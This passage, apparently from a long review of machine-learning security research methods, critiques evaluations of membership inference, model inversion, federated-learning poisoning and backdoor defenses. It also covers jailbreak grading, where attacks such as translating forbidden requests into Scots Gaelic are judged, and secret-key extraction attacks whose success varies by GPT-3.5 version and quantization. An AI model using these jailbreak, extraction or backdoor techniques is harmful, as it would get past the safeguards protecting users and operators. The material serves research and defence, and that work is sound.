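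Das and colleagues are a little harsh in describing the published attacks as worse than chance. Their word-based methods learned from labeled members and non-members of the same dataset, which a real attacker may not have. Some of their margins over the published attacks are tiny, and they had to build substitutes for two datasets that weren't public. On BookMIA, a dataset of book excerpts, the blind method had a 91.4 percent chance of ranking a random member above a random non-member, against 88.0 percent for the published attack. The blind method's figure fell to 80.3 percent when they ensured that no author appeared in both the training and test parts.

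None of this makes the published results reliable, however. If a method that doesn't use the model scores 80 percent, an attack that scores 88 may have learned something from the model, or it may be better at recognising old books. A publisher using such an attack to prove that a company had trained on its books couldn't rule out the second explanation. Das and colleagues recommend testing on models whose developers set aside a random part of the data before training, such as those trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. A method that doesn't use the model should then do no better than chance.

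### What an outsider could prove

Even with a fair split, the usual evaluation gives the attacker help that an outsider wouldn't have. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) re-tests LiRA with 256 shadow models and removes some of that help.

Earlier evaluations often attacked models that were far too confident about their training data. The standard CIFAR-10 classifier's average loss was 71 times as high on new images as on its training images, although its accuracy fell only from 99.94 to 93.63 percent. Jebreel and colleagues reduced this loss ratio to below 2 with ordinary techniques against overfitting, such as varying the training images more and switching off random parts of the network during training. They also tried starting from a model already trained on a large image collection. Both approaches slightly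 improved accuracy, so a company would have good reason to use them even if it weren't concerned about privacy.

Researchers had also commonly set LiRA's threshold using the target model's own scores and the correct membership labels, which the attacker is trying to find out. With about 25,000 non-members, a false positive rate of 0.001 percent then allows no false alarms, so every accusation is correct by construction. An outsider has to choose the threshold on the shadow models, and it may not work as well on the target. Tests also usually make half of the candidates members. In practice, members may be 1 percent of the people an attacker is curious about, which makes false alarms matter much more.

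| CIFAR-10 classifier | Accuracy on new images | Members found at a 0.1% false positive rate | Correct accusations if 1% of candidates are members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 93.6% | 10.3% | 94.7% |
| Less overfitting | 94.1% | 2.7% | 66.5% |
| Less overfitting, pretrained model | 97.0% | 0.5% | 49.1% |

The last column gives averages over 256 target models, using a threshold chosen from the shadow models and intended to give a false positive rate of 0.001 percent. For the less overfitted classifier, the standard deviation of the false positive rate was 14 times its mean, so a few models must have produced most of the false positives. An attacker can't know in advance whether the target is one of them.

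LiRA also flagged different images when Jebreel and colleagues repeated the whole experiment. Over twelve runs that differed only in their random choices, it flagged 4,833 images at least once but only 367 in every run. Its ranking of all images from most to least exposed was much more stable, with an average correlation of about 0.83 between runs. Jebreel and colleagues conclude that LiRA is better at ranking records by risk than at picking out a few vulnerable ones from a single run.

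LiRA still works very well against an overfitted model, even with a realistic threshold and few members. To show that it threatens a deployed model, an evaluation needs a target trained as a competent company would train it, a threshold chosen without knowing which records are members, a stated share of members and repeated runs. These conditions come from one research group and aren't yet standard practice, but each removes an advantage that an outside attacker wouldn't have.

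### The most exposed record

Some people can face a high privacy risk even when the average risk is low. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) measured the risk to each image separately, using 20,000 CIFAR-10 models, each trained on a random half of the images. Across the whole dataset, the membership inference attack LiRA found about 4 percent of members at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. For the most exposed image, it detected membership 99.9 percent of the time. The most exposed images tended to be mislabeled or odd, such as a boat on land or people labeled "truck".

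This is compatible with the instability Jebreel and colleagues found. Many of the images LiRA flags are borderline cases that it flags in some runs and not others, while a few are exposed in almost every run. An attacker may not know which flags to trust, but this uncertainty does little for the people whose records are exposed in almost every run.

Aerni and colleagues make the point with a deliberately absurd defense. It is a program that protects everyone in the dataset perfectly except for one person, whose membership it announces. If the dataset $D$ has $|D|$ records, then every attack on it satisfies

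$$\text{share of members found} \le \text{false positive rate} + \frac{1}{|D|},$$

so the defense looks better and better as the dataset grows, although the one person never gets any privacy.

Training thousands of models for every defense would take too much compute, so Aerni and colleagues insert 500 "canaries", records designed to be as vulnerable as the most vulnerable real ones, and measure the attack only on those. This requires only 64 models. Images with random wrong labels usually make good canaries, because a model can predict those labels only by memorising them.

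"Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses Are Misleading" re-tested five defenses, and the measured leakage rose by a factor of between 2 and more than 50. One defense trains its final model only on synthetic images, labeled by a model that saw the private data. On average, it looked like one of the most private of the five, but the attack found 72.2 percent of its canaries (training examples chosen to represent the most vulnerable data) at a 0.1 percent false positive rate, the second-worst result. Another defense, HAMP, scrambles the model's confidence scores. The standard attack identified only 2.1 percent of ordinary training examples, while an attack that used only the predicted labels identified almost three times as many.

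Testing SELENA required a different kind of canary, a mislabeled image that could have a duplicate in the training data. SELENA trains several "teacher" models on overlapping parts of the data, then trains a final model to imitate, for each image, only the teachers that were not trained on that image. Its designers proved that this leaks nothing about an image to an attacker who looks at that image alone. But a near-copy elsewhere in the data can reveal the information, because some of the teachers that label the copy were trained on the original. The attack found 13.8 percent of mislabeled images, and 52.7 percent when each could have a duplicate. SELENA's designers had thought such cases unlikely, but Aerni and colleagues found examples in CIFAR-10.

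Researchers had also misjudged the main alternative in the other direction. Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) limits how much any one record can change the model at each training step and adds random noise. It comes with a proof that, for every record and every attack,

$$\text{true positive rate} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{false positive rate} + \delta,$$

where $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ depend on the training settings and $\delta$ is tiny. With $\varepsilon = 1$, an attack with a 0.1 percent false positive rate can find a member at most about 0.27 percent of the time. With $\varepsilon = 8$, the limit is above 100 percent, so it rules out almost nothing at that false positive rate.

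The papers on the five defenses had compared them, if at all, with versions of DP-SGD that had no more than 80 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a baseline weak enough to make almost any defense look attractive. Aerni and colleagues instead tuned DP-SGD for accuracy and gave up a meaningful privacy guarantee, since the rival defenses didn't offer one either. At 88 percent accuracy, with $\varepsilon$ above 3,000, DP-SGD leaked a tenth as much as HAMP, the best of the five. At 91 percent, rivals of similar accuracy leaked at least 5.5 times as much as DP-SGD.

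All of these tests used one dataset, and DP-SGD's advantage did not extend to the highest accuracies. Two of the five defenses reached 92 to 93 percent accuracy, and when Aerni and colleagues pushed DP-SGD to about 92 percent, it also failed to protect the most exposed records. Classifying the rarest images correctly may be impossible without memorising similar ones.

### Faces rebuilt from a model

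In a model inversion attack, the attacker tries to reconstruct what the training data looked like. Against a face recogniser, the attacker uses a generator, a program that turns a list of numbers into a realistic face. The attacker adjusts the numbers until the recogniser identifies the face as the targeted person with high confidence. A separate classifier then checks whether the reconstructed face resembles that person.

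Designers of defenses have often tested them against a standard attack with its published settings. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, changed the attack's loss function and made its steps ten times as large. On FaceScrub, a collection of face photographs, the attack's success rate rose from 10.5 to 69.2 percent against a defense called NegLS, and from 40.1 to 87.3 percent against another called Trap-MID. Without any defense, it rose from 82.3 to 96.9 percent. NegLS therefore still gives some protection, but it lowers the stronger attack's success rate by only about 28 points, compared with about 72 for the standard attack.

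The choice of judge mattered just as much. For a face recogniser hardened by adversarial training, the standard judge identified the right person in 43.0 percent of the reconstructions. A judge also trained adversarially identified the right person in 90.1 percent of the same images. Smith and colleagues don't treat either judge as correct. Comparing them with human judgments would help decide between them, because the harm depends on whether a person would recognise the face.

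### Useless answers counted as successes

Jailbreak research depends on graders in the same way. One paper reported that translating harmful requests into Scots Gaelic worked 43 percent of the time on GPT-4, and showed the beginning of an answer that seemed to explain how to make a bomb. When Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce this in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, the model didn't refuse, but its answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

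To test how far automatic graders can be trusted, Souly and colleagues used 17 jailbreaks to put 60 forbidden requests to four models. Few of the jailbreaks worked on the first three models, so to get enough harmful answers they added Dolphin, whose developer had removed its safety training. Five people rated each of the 1,361 answers from 0 (no success) to 1 (full success), and the researchers took the median as the correct score when evaluating the automatic graders.

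| Grader | Average score minus human score | Average error, all answers | Average error, answers people scored above 0 | Agreement on the ranking of jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.48 | 0.58 | 0.37 | −0.39 |
| PAIR | +0.15 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| OpenAI moderation filter | −0.16 | 0.20 | 0.76 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench | +0.01 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT | +0.01 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.85 |

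PAIR asks a language model how badly an answer violates ethical, legal or safety guidelines, and HarmBench is a model trained to classify answers. StrongREJECT, the grader by Souly and colleagues, asks a language model whether the answer is a refusal and how specific and convincing it is. With the last two ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, the score is

$$(1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}.$$

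A long answer full of threats but without usable information scores close to zero.

The last column shows the correlation between each grader's ranking of the jailbreaks and people's ranking, where 1 means the two match exactly. The grader that searches for refusal phrases had a negative correlation, so it tended to rank the jailbreaks backwards. Souly and colleagues suggest this is because jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training also tend to make the model less capable. A grader that checks only for refusals would give the top score to an attack that makes a model produce nonsense.

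A little algebra shows why lenient graders do the most harm when an attack rarely works. Suppose the true success rate is $p$, the grader recognises a share $s$ of real successes, and it wrongly passes a share $f$ of failures. The reported rate is

$$m = s\,p + f\,(1 - p).$$

With $p$ at 5 percent, $s$ at 95 percent and $f$ at 20 percent, the reported rate $m$ is almost 24 percent, and four-fifths of the reported successes are grading errors. If researchers know $s$ and $f$, they can recover the true rate as $p = (m - f)/(s - f)$.

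To estimate $s$ and $f$, researchers can have people label a random sample of answers without seeing the grader's verdicts. They should do this separately for each attack, because an attack that produces nonsense will have a different $f$ from one that produces polite evasions. The sample needs enough successful and failed answers. If $f$ is around 20 percent, labeling 400 failed answers estimates it to within about 4 percentage points. With too few successes, a grader can miss most of the harm and still have a low average error. For example, the OpenAI filter's average error over all answers was slightly smaller than PAIR's, but the filter missed most of the harm in the answers that people had scored above zero.

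Requests that a model would answer without a jailbreak can also inflate the jailbreak's success rate. One popular set includes a question about using cannabis edibles, which GPT-4 answers when asked directly. A fair baseline test sends every request without the jailbreak first, then counts only the additional successes the jailbreak produces. Souly and colleagues chose 313 requests that the leading models all refused when asked directly.

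StrongREJECT compared its own grader with others, using requests from its own collection and models from 2023 or early 2024, so the comparison would need fresh human labels before anyone relied on it for newer models. But HarmBench, built by another group, did almost as well, so it is less likely that the comparison merely favoured StrongREJECT's own grader.

### How many phones would an attacker need?

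In federated learning, many devices train one model together without sharing their data. In each round, a server sends the current model to a random selection of devices, each device trains it on its own data, and the server averages the changes they send back. An attacker who controls some of the devices can send harmful changes to ruin the model or plant a backdoor.

The threat model matters more here than the attack method, and attack papers often leave it vague. Research on model theft has the same problem. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 47 papers on stealing image classifiers in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, and only a small fraction explicitly defined a threat model. *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) was an early critical evaluation of poisoning attacks on federated learning in production. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the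 Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) list assumptions that make such attacks look stronger than they are. Some papers let the attacker control 20 to 50 percent of the devices, or assume that a fixed number of malicious devices takes part in every round. Others let the attacker see the model updates that honest devices send.

Suppose there are 100 devices and the server picks 10 at random in each round. Chen and colleagues calculate that an attacker must control 71 of the 100 to have a 99 percent chance of getting at least four malicious devices into a round. Their calculation treats the ten picks as independent. Since the server picks ten different devices, 69 are enough. If the attacker controls five devices, the server would pick four or more of them in about one of every 4,000 rounds.

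Another of their calculations understates the chance of an attack lasting five rounds in a row. They put it at $0.1^5$, or 0.001 percent, and call it almost impossible, but that is the chance that one particular device is picked in five particular rounds. An attacker with five of the 100 devices has at least one of them picked in a given round about 42 percent of the time, and in five given rounds in a row about 1.2 percent of the time. Over 1,000 rounds of training, that attacker can expect about seven such streaks.

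Attackers can also multiply their changes to cancel out the server's averaging. If the server averages ten equal contributions, an attacker who controls one device can send ten times the intended change. Papers that rely on this trick often assume that the server can't inspect individual contributions because the system uses secure aggregation, which reveals only their sum. But five of the nine industry platforms that Chen and colleagues surveyed didn't offer secure aggregation, so a server on those platforms could look for suspiciously large contributions. However, only three of the 14 industry and academic platforms in the survey included methods of combining contributions that are meant to resist poisoning.

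Chen and colleagues then re-ran representative attacks on images, text and tables, with random selection and with devices that differed in their data, speed and connections. The results depended much more on the dataset and were less stable than under the usual assumptions. Several attacks that had looked consistently strong either became less effective or clearly damaged the model's performance on ordinary inputs. Such damage is a serious drawback for someone planting a backdoor because it may alert the operator. Chen and colleagues therefore want papers to report how an attack performs over time and how much it reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs, as well as its success in the final round.

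The study lowers the estimate of the risk without ruling it out, and it covers systems with many consumer devices, such as phones. If five hospitals train a model together and all take part in every round, an attacker who breaks into one controls 20 percent of the participants each time. The assumptions that are unrealistic for phones would be accurate for these hospitals.

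## Audits of the published literature

Repeating an experiment tests one paper at a time, and the papers people choose to re-test may not be typical. An audit checks many papers to find out how common certain methodological errors are.

### How an audit works

Auditors first set a rule for choosing papers, such as every paper on a topic at certain conferences in certain years, so that they can't pick only the bad ones. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, followed PRISMA, a published standard for reporting how reviewers searched for and screened their sources. They selected 53 papers on attacks against models that use tabular data, such as loan applications.

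The auditors then define a list of recurring errors, usually called pitfalls. Two reviewers read each paper separately, label each pitfall as present, partly present or absent, and then settle their disagreements. Because an error can be common without affecting results much, the auditors also take a few published systems, remove or introduce the error, and measure how much the result changes.

Two reviewers who labeled papers at random would still agree some of the time. Auditors therefore report a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, such as Cohen's kappa:

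$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of labels on which the reviewers agreed and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, report 81.5 percent agreement and a kappa of 0.712 for their audit of 66 papers, which implies that $p_e$ was about 36 percent.

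### Ten pitfalls in thirty papers

Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, examined 30 papers from four leading security conferences over the previous ten years. Most of these papers use machine learning for a security task, such as detecting malicious software (malware), and don't study attacks on the models themselves. The audit looked for ten pitfalls:

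- Sampling bias: the data don't represent what the system would meet in use.
- Label inaccuracy: some of the "correct" answers are wrong or unstable.
- Data snooping: the model learns from information it wouldn't have in practice, such as the test data.
- Spurious correlations: the model relies on a feature of the dataset that has nothing to do with the task.
- Biased parameter selection: the researchers tune settings on the test data.
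- Inappropriate baseline: they leave out simple or established methods from the comparison.
- Inappropriate performance measures: the reported score hides errors that matter in use.
- Base rate fallacy: they ignore how rare attacks are when interpreting a score.
- Lab-only evaluation: they don't discuss the system's practical limits.
- Inappropriate threat model: they ignore attacks on the machine learning itself.

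Every paper had at least three of the ten pitfalls. Sampling bias was at least partly present in 90 percent of the papers and data snooping in 73 percent. Inappropriate threat models, lab-only evaluations and inappropriate performance measures each affected more than half. The papers discussed only 22 percent of their pitfalls.

The reviewers agreed well, scoring 0.832 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance. But they had met regularly and revised their definitions twice, so a new team working only from the written definitions might agree less. Arp and colleagues also asked 135 of the audited papers' authors for their views. The 49 who replied had written 13 of the 30 papers, and all accepted that their paper might have at least one pitfall. On average they agreed with 63 percent of the findings.

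The percentages are rough. Arp and colleagues chose the 30 papers as representative examples and concede that the selection isn't free from bias. Even if they had drawn the papers at random, a finding of 27 out of 30 would be compatible with a true share of about 73 to 98 percent.

Researchers still use the list. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends reading it before designing an experiment. The guide also credits the audit with quantifying how much of the reported performance is due to the pitfalls. This overstates what the audit did, because Arp and colleagues measured this only in four case studies.

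### Shortcuts in the data

One case study concerned Android malware, where researchers often take harmless apps from Google's store and malicious ones from wherever they can find them, often Chinese app markets. Arp and colleagues trained the detector Drebin on 10,000 harmless apps from Google's store and 1,000 malicious apps from two Chinese markets, and it caught 96.4 percent of the malware. When the malicious apps also came from Google's store, it caught 84.6 percent. The detector had partly learned where an app came from, since one of the five features that most strongly marked an app as harmless was the web address of Google's store.

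Accuracy fell only from 99.4 to 98.0 percent, so the problem was barely visible in that measure. With ten harmless apps for every malicious one, a program that labeled every app harmless would be right 91 percent of the time.

In another case study, Arp and colleagues re-tested VulDeePecker, a neural network that looks for security flaws in source code. They noticed that some buffer sizes (the amount of memory a program reserves for data) occurred almost only in safe code. For example, 115 of 116 buffers of size 32 were in safe snippets. This is weak evidence of a shortcut, because such sizes were rare and are not in the network's input. Before training, a program replaces numbers with generic names and cuts each snippet to 50 tokens. These steps sometimes remove the information needed to tell whether the code is safe.

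The comparison with a simpler method is more convincing. At a false positive rate of 2.9 percent, a linear classifier that used only runs of three tokens found 96.3 percent of the flawed snippets, while VulDeePecker found 81.8 percent. The linear classifier had about one-eighteenth as many parameters and no information about how the code fits together. VulDeePecker had therefore probably learned to recognise telltale combinations of tokens without modelling what the code does.

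Language models have the same problem. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which models couldn't distinguish flawed functions from their repaired versions. The models still got top scores on standard tests, even after researchers removed the code's structure.

A simple baseline also outperformed a complex system in network security. Kitsune, an intrusion detector, computes 115 features for each packet of network traffic and feeds them to 13 small neural networks. Arp and colleagues compared it with a rule that only counts packets in a ten-second window and raises an alarm if the count is unusual. On a recording of an attack by the Mirai malware, at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, the rule detected 99.6 percent of malicious packets and Kitsune detected 88.2 percent. The attack was so conspicuous that counting packets was enough to detect it. Results on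 this recording therefore can't justify Kitsune's complexity, though Kitsune may still be useful against quieter attacks, which the rule might well miss.

Some results largely hold up after a pitfall is corrected. Two methods for identifying the author of a program seemed to work on entries to a programming contest, where contestants often paste in personal templates they don't use. When Arp and colleagues removed the unused code from the test programs, accuracy fell by 48 percent. When they also removed it from the training programs and retrained the methods, accuracy was only 6 to 7 percent below the original, so the methods could identify authors almost as well without the templates they had relied on.

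### Training on data from the future

Malware changes constantly, so a detector's score depends on the dates of its training and test data. Pendlebury and colleagues examined this effect in *TESSERACT* (2019). Researchers often test a malware detector by collecting several years of programs, shuffling them, training on a random part, and testing on the rest. Some of the training programs are then newer than some of the test programs, which could never happen with a detector in use. Arp and colleagues call this temporal snooping.

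Suppose a detector catches 95 percent of malware from families it saw in training and 50 percent from new families. After shuffling, almost every family in the test data also has members in the training data, so the detector catches about 95 percent. Now suppose its designers train it on programs up to December and test it on the following year, when 60 percent of malware comes from new families. It then catches

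$$0.4 \times 95 + 0.6 \times 50 = 68$$

percent. Nothing about the method has changed except that it can no longer learn from next year's malware.

If the malicious programs in a collection are mostly older than the harmless ones, a detector can do well just by recognising old software. A fair test needs harmless and malicious programs from the same period, with all the training data older than all the test data. It also needs a realistic ratio of harmless to malicious programs, because base rates affect the results.

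Splitting training and test data by date can underestimate how well a malware detector would work in deployment if the designers train it only once, because a company would probably retrain it as new malware appeared. Reporting the detection rate for each month after training lets readers see how quickly the detector gets worse and how often it would need retraining.

Arp and colleagues point out that knowledge of the test data can influence a method's design even when the data is split carefully, because researchers design new methods with a well-known dataset's peculiarities in mind. They recommend adding tests on more recent data.

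### Nine pitfalls of research with language models

Evertz and colleagues extended the method to research that uses language models for security tasks or studies their security. They reviewed all 72 papers that met their criteria at eight leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024, which is a stricter selection than picking representative examples. Fifteen researchers took part, and each paper had two reviewers who labeled it independently. Evertz and colleagues also added a label, "likely present", for problems that were probable but had no direct evidence in the paper.

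| Pitfall | Papers fully or partly affected | Papers likely affected | Affected papers that discuss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data from the internet, unchecked for poisoning | 3 | 17 | 0 |
| Unchecked labels written by a language model | 14 | 1 | 9 |
| Data leakage: the model may have seen the test data | 20 | 27 | 10 |
| Training on text written by language models | 10 | not given | 0 |
| Spurious correlations | 5 | 17 | 2 |
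| Input cut off because it is too long for the model | 18 | 6 | 10 |
| One prompt for all models, or a poor one | 18 | 5 | 5 |
| Conclusions extended to untested models | 33 | 1 | 5 |
| Exact model not identified | 62 | 0 | 0 |

All 72 papers had at least one pitfall, and they discussed only 15.7 percent of the occurrences. In 53 papers (73.6 percent), none of the models were described fully enough to be identified, and another nine papers had this problem for some of their models. None of these 62 papers mentioned the problem.

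It is not as striking as it sounds that every paper had a pitfall. If the nine pitfalls occurred independently at the rates in the table's first column of figures, only one or two of the 72 papers would avoid them all. That number is so low mainly because many papers left out model details, and a paper failed if it omitted even one relevant detail, such as the model's version or degree of compression.

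Some labels also needed a lot of judgment. The average agreement between reviewers was a kappa of 0.55, which Evertz and colleagues call solid but which counts as moderate on a widely used scale. The pairs of reviewers resolved most disagreements in conversation, and only 25 of the 648 labels went to a larger group. The reviewers could therefore reach agreement, but another team might have chosen different labels.

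*Chasing Shadows* contains a few numerical errors. It gives 8 of 72 papers as 15.3 percent, but the correct figure is 11.1 percent. The count of 8 is probably right, because it fits the stated 60 percent rate of discussion (9 of 15 affected papers). The paper reports data leakage as both 65.2 and 57 percent, and cut-off input as both 33.3 and 28 percent. The higher percentages and the stated rates of discussion match the counts of 47 and 24 papers. These errors don't change the conclusions, but the counts are safer to cite than the percentages.

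To study cut-off input, Evertz and colleagues measured the length of flawed functions in three collections of source code. About half were longer than 512 tokens, which was the input limit of at least one model in eight of the 15 papers on finding flaws. A model can't detect a flaw if the faulty line comes after the cut. Small, older models have this limit, but today's leading models accept far longer inputs. The audit was published in December 2025 but covered papers from 2023 and 2024, so it doesn't show how common the problem is in current work.

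### Which version of the model?

To see whether missing model details matter, Evertz and colleagues gave models a secret key, told them to keep it confidential, and tried 16 kinds of attack to extract it. They made about 1,000 attempts on each version of each model. The attacks succeeded 4.63 percent of the time against GPT-3.5 Turbo version 1106 and 16.11 percent of the time against version 0125. A paper that named only "GPT-3.5 Turbo" could have reported either figure, and someone who got the other could have wrongly called it an error.

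Evertz and colleagues also call the differences between versions of other models notable, but some could be due to chance. The two versions of GPT-4 had success rates of 9.56 and 8.05 percent, a difference of about 1.5 points. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 1.3 points. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the difference of 11.5 points is more than eight times its standard error.

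The model version can affect a defender's results too. Evertz and colleagues repeated an earlier study on detecting hateful posts, which had identified its model only as GPT-4. One version found 82 percent of the hateful posts, another 41 percent and a third 62 percent. But these weren't all versions of one model. The audit lists the second under GPT-4 Turbo elsewhere, and the third was GPT-4.1. The experiment still shows how much results can differ between models that could all be called GPT-4, but it overstates how much updates to a single model change the result.

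Downloadable models come in quantized versions, which store each parameter with fewer bits to save memory. Evertz and colleagues ran the same secret-key attacks on several quantized models from two suppliers, Ollama and TheBloke. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Model and supplier | 2 bits | 4 bits | 8 bits | Uncompressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B, Ollama | 69.5% | 15.5% | 14.3% | 18.2% |
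| CodeLlama 7B, TheBloke | 67.4% | 58.2% | 63.3% | 19.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, Ollama | 1.6% | 4.0% | 5.7% | 6.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, TheBloke | 13.9% | 29.6% | 6.6% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Ollama | 32.3% | 16.9% | 10.0% | 21.2% |

Evertz and colleagues conclude that heavily compressed models appear more vulnerable. That holds for CodeLlama and Llama 3.1, but Ollama's Llama 2 was least vulnerable at 2 bits. At 4 bits, attacks on CodeLlama succeeded 15.5 percent of the time with one supplier's copy and 58.2 percent with the other's. Attack success differed even between the uncompressed copies of Llama 2, so compression can't be the only cause. Someone repeating such a test would therefore need the exact file and the software that ran it, not just the number of bits.

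### Test answers in the training data

If a model has seen the test data during training, its score partly measures memory. Suppose its accuracy on new examples is $a$, a share $l$ of the test data has leaked, and it gets every leaked example right. Its measured accuracy is then

$$a + l\,(1 - a).$$

If $a$ is 50 percent and $l$ is 20 percent, the measured accuracy is 60 percent. The increase is proportional to the leak and largest for models that do badly on new examples.

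Evertz and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained the small model CodeT5+ to find flawed functions. They measured its F1 score, which combines the share of flaws found with the share of alarms that are correct and has a maximum of 1. Adding a fifth of the test data to the training data raised the score by 0.08 to 0.11 on three datasets, and the score kept rising almost linearly as they added more. But this is a severe kind of leak, because the model was trained on each leaked function ten times with its correct label, while a large model's training data might include the same function once, without a label, among billions of documents.

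The prevalence figure for leakage is also uncertain. In 27 of the 47 affected papers, leakage was only labeled "likely present", for instance because the test data was public before the model's developer finished collecting training data. Evertz and colleagues tested this suspicion on PrimeVul, a dataset of real flaws from well-known public software. They gave seven models the first half of each of 100 functions and 100 descriptions of code changes, and asked for the rest. No model reproduced any of the missing halves, even approximately.

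They call this strong evidence that leakage is unlikely for PrimeVul, which goes somewhat too far because a model can benefit from an example it can't recite. They also searched public web archives for the software projects and found nothing, but they checked only the archives listed in the 2020 GPT-3 paper, and most of the models they tested are much newer. The result is still a good reason not to treat "likely present" as "present".

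The label for training on text written by language models is an even weaker indicator of the harm it is supposed to identify. The audit calls this pitfall model collapse, because a model can get worse when it repeatedly trains on its own output. In the experiment, a small code-writing model was trained on its predecessor's output for ten generations, and its output became steadily stranger by the standards of the first model. But the reviewers applied the label to any paper that used such text in training even once. The experiment provides little evidence about the effect of a single round, or of mixing real and generated text.

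### Agents that learn by trial and error

McFadden and colleagues audited research on deep reinforcement learning for cybersecurity, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest reward. The trained system might defend a computer network or search a website for flaws. From the 1,603 papers their search found, they kept those that came from highly ranked conferences or had more than ten citations a year, then removed any that were off topic, which left 66. They checked these for 11 pitfalls and found an average of 5.8 per paper, with at least two in each.

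Of the 66 papers, 47 (71.2 percent) made realistic assumptions about deployment, meaning that a real user could meet the method's requirements. The same number of papers did not fully show that the agent had finished learning before the researchers stopped its training.

Most papers had realistic assumptions, which is evidence against the idea that this research generally ignores practice. However, the reviewers judged this from reading the papers, and they chose the milder label when they couldn't agree. A paper can also have realistic assumptions but an unrealistic test. More than half of the papers didn't fully account for how attackers, software and networks change over time.

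In one experiment, the results depended on a small assumption about who moves first. An agent trained in a simulated network where it always moved before the attacker scored −17.2 when tested in that order and −72.7 when the attacker moved first, where 0 is the best possible score. Choosing the order at random during training removed most of this difference. The agent then scored −19.9 when it moved first and −28.4 when the attacker did.

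Another experiment is less convincing. McFadden and colleagues tested an agent that searches for website flaws. When they gave it a more precise description of its own attempts, the share of flaws it found rose from 75.2 to 85.3 percent over 20 runs. They call the improvement significant, but the 95 percent confidence intervals (59.4 to 90.9 and 76.7 to 94.0) overlap so much that the difference could easily be due to chance.

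Comparing the audits can't show whether research practice is improving. Each covers a different kind of research, and a longer list of pitfalls or a stricter definition raises the number counted per paper.

### Backdoor defenses

In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) recorded how designers tested 183 backdoor defenses. Most entries were facts, such as which datasets a paper used, and recording them took less judgment than deciding whether a paper had made an error. The designers tested more than 73 percent of the defenses on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but only about 20 percent on the more difficult ImageNet. Only about 5 percent of the papers reported how long the defense takes to run.

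The introduction says that designers "almost never" test against attackers who know about the defense, but in the audit's own data about 58 percent consider such an attacker. Considering one does not guarantee a good test, since image defenses with adaptive evaluations have repeatedly failed.

Abad and colleagues then ran 15 of the defenses against five attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On MNIST, a defense called PDB kept accuracy at about 99 percent and the attack success rate below 10 percent, but on ImageNet it didn't finish within ten hours. Only Metasift worked well on ImageNet, with accuracy between about 66 and 80 percent and an attack success rate of at most about 1 percent. The others failed to stop the attacks, ruined the model's ordinary accuracy or didn't finish.

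Abad and colleagues ran all the defenses with their default settings, and they acknowledge that this probably made some look worse than they are. The choice is defensible because someone protecting a model doesn't know which attack to tune for. But the tests only measure how well a defense works without adjustment, so they don't refute a designer's claim of good results after tuning.

### What researchers choose to study

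An audit can also count topics instead of errors. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 89 percent tested only neural networks, 63 percent focused on images and 80 percent used standard benchmark datasets.

These choices limit how far the papers' results apply to other systems. Banks and insurers, for instance, often apply machine learning to tables of data, and Dyrmishi and colleagues explain why methods from image research don't apply directly to such data. Changing "employed" to "unemployed" in a loan application alters only one entry, but it may also change the correct decision, so the model may be right to change its output. An attacker also has to keep related entries consistent. If the form lists a mortgage, a credit card debt and their total, an attacker who changes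 one of the three has to keep the sum right, or a simple check will reject the form.

A count of topics doesn't measure the quality of the papers, and this one only includes papers from before most research on chatbots began. Heavy use of standard datasets isn't always a fault, because it lets researchers compare methods directly.

### Can anyone run the code?

About 80 percent of the 183 papers on backdoor defenses released source code, but that code may not work. Abad and colleagues chose only defenses with code they could run, so their experiments can't measure how often published code fails. Even so, one defense couldn't process greyscale images without changes, and several ran out of time or memory on large datasets. The closest direct measurement is still for image defenses, where Carlini and colleagues could run only 46 of 211.

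Running the code may not reproduce the result if the paper leaves out the settings. Of the 66 reinforcement learning papers, 21 reported all of them, 24 reported some and 21 reported none. McFadden and colleagues trained agents to defend the simulated network, using four sets of settings 20 times each, and found that changing one setting, such as the learning rate, could drastically change the final score. Chance can also make two agents trained with identical settings turn out quite different. Only 22 of the 66 papers properly analysed how much results varied across several training runs, so a good score in the others may have come from a lucky run.

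## Attacks tried on products in use

A model is only one part of a product. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a typical system as a chain that collects an input, preprocesses it, passes it to the model, and may process the model's output further before anything happens. An attacker has to get through the whole chain to do harm. Suppose someone wants to email malware to a victim whose provider scans attachments with machine learning. Even if the attacker knows how to fool the model, several things can go wrong:

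- The altered file may no longer run, or may run without doing its damage.
- The provider may convert or trim the file before the model sees it, which can undo the alteration.
- Another check may block the file whatever the model decides, such as a list of known malware or a ban on certain file types.
- The attacker may get no response, or a late one, and so can't tell which version worked.
- The provider may replace the model before the attacker sends the file.

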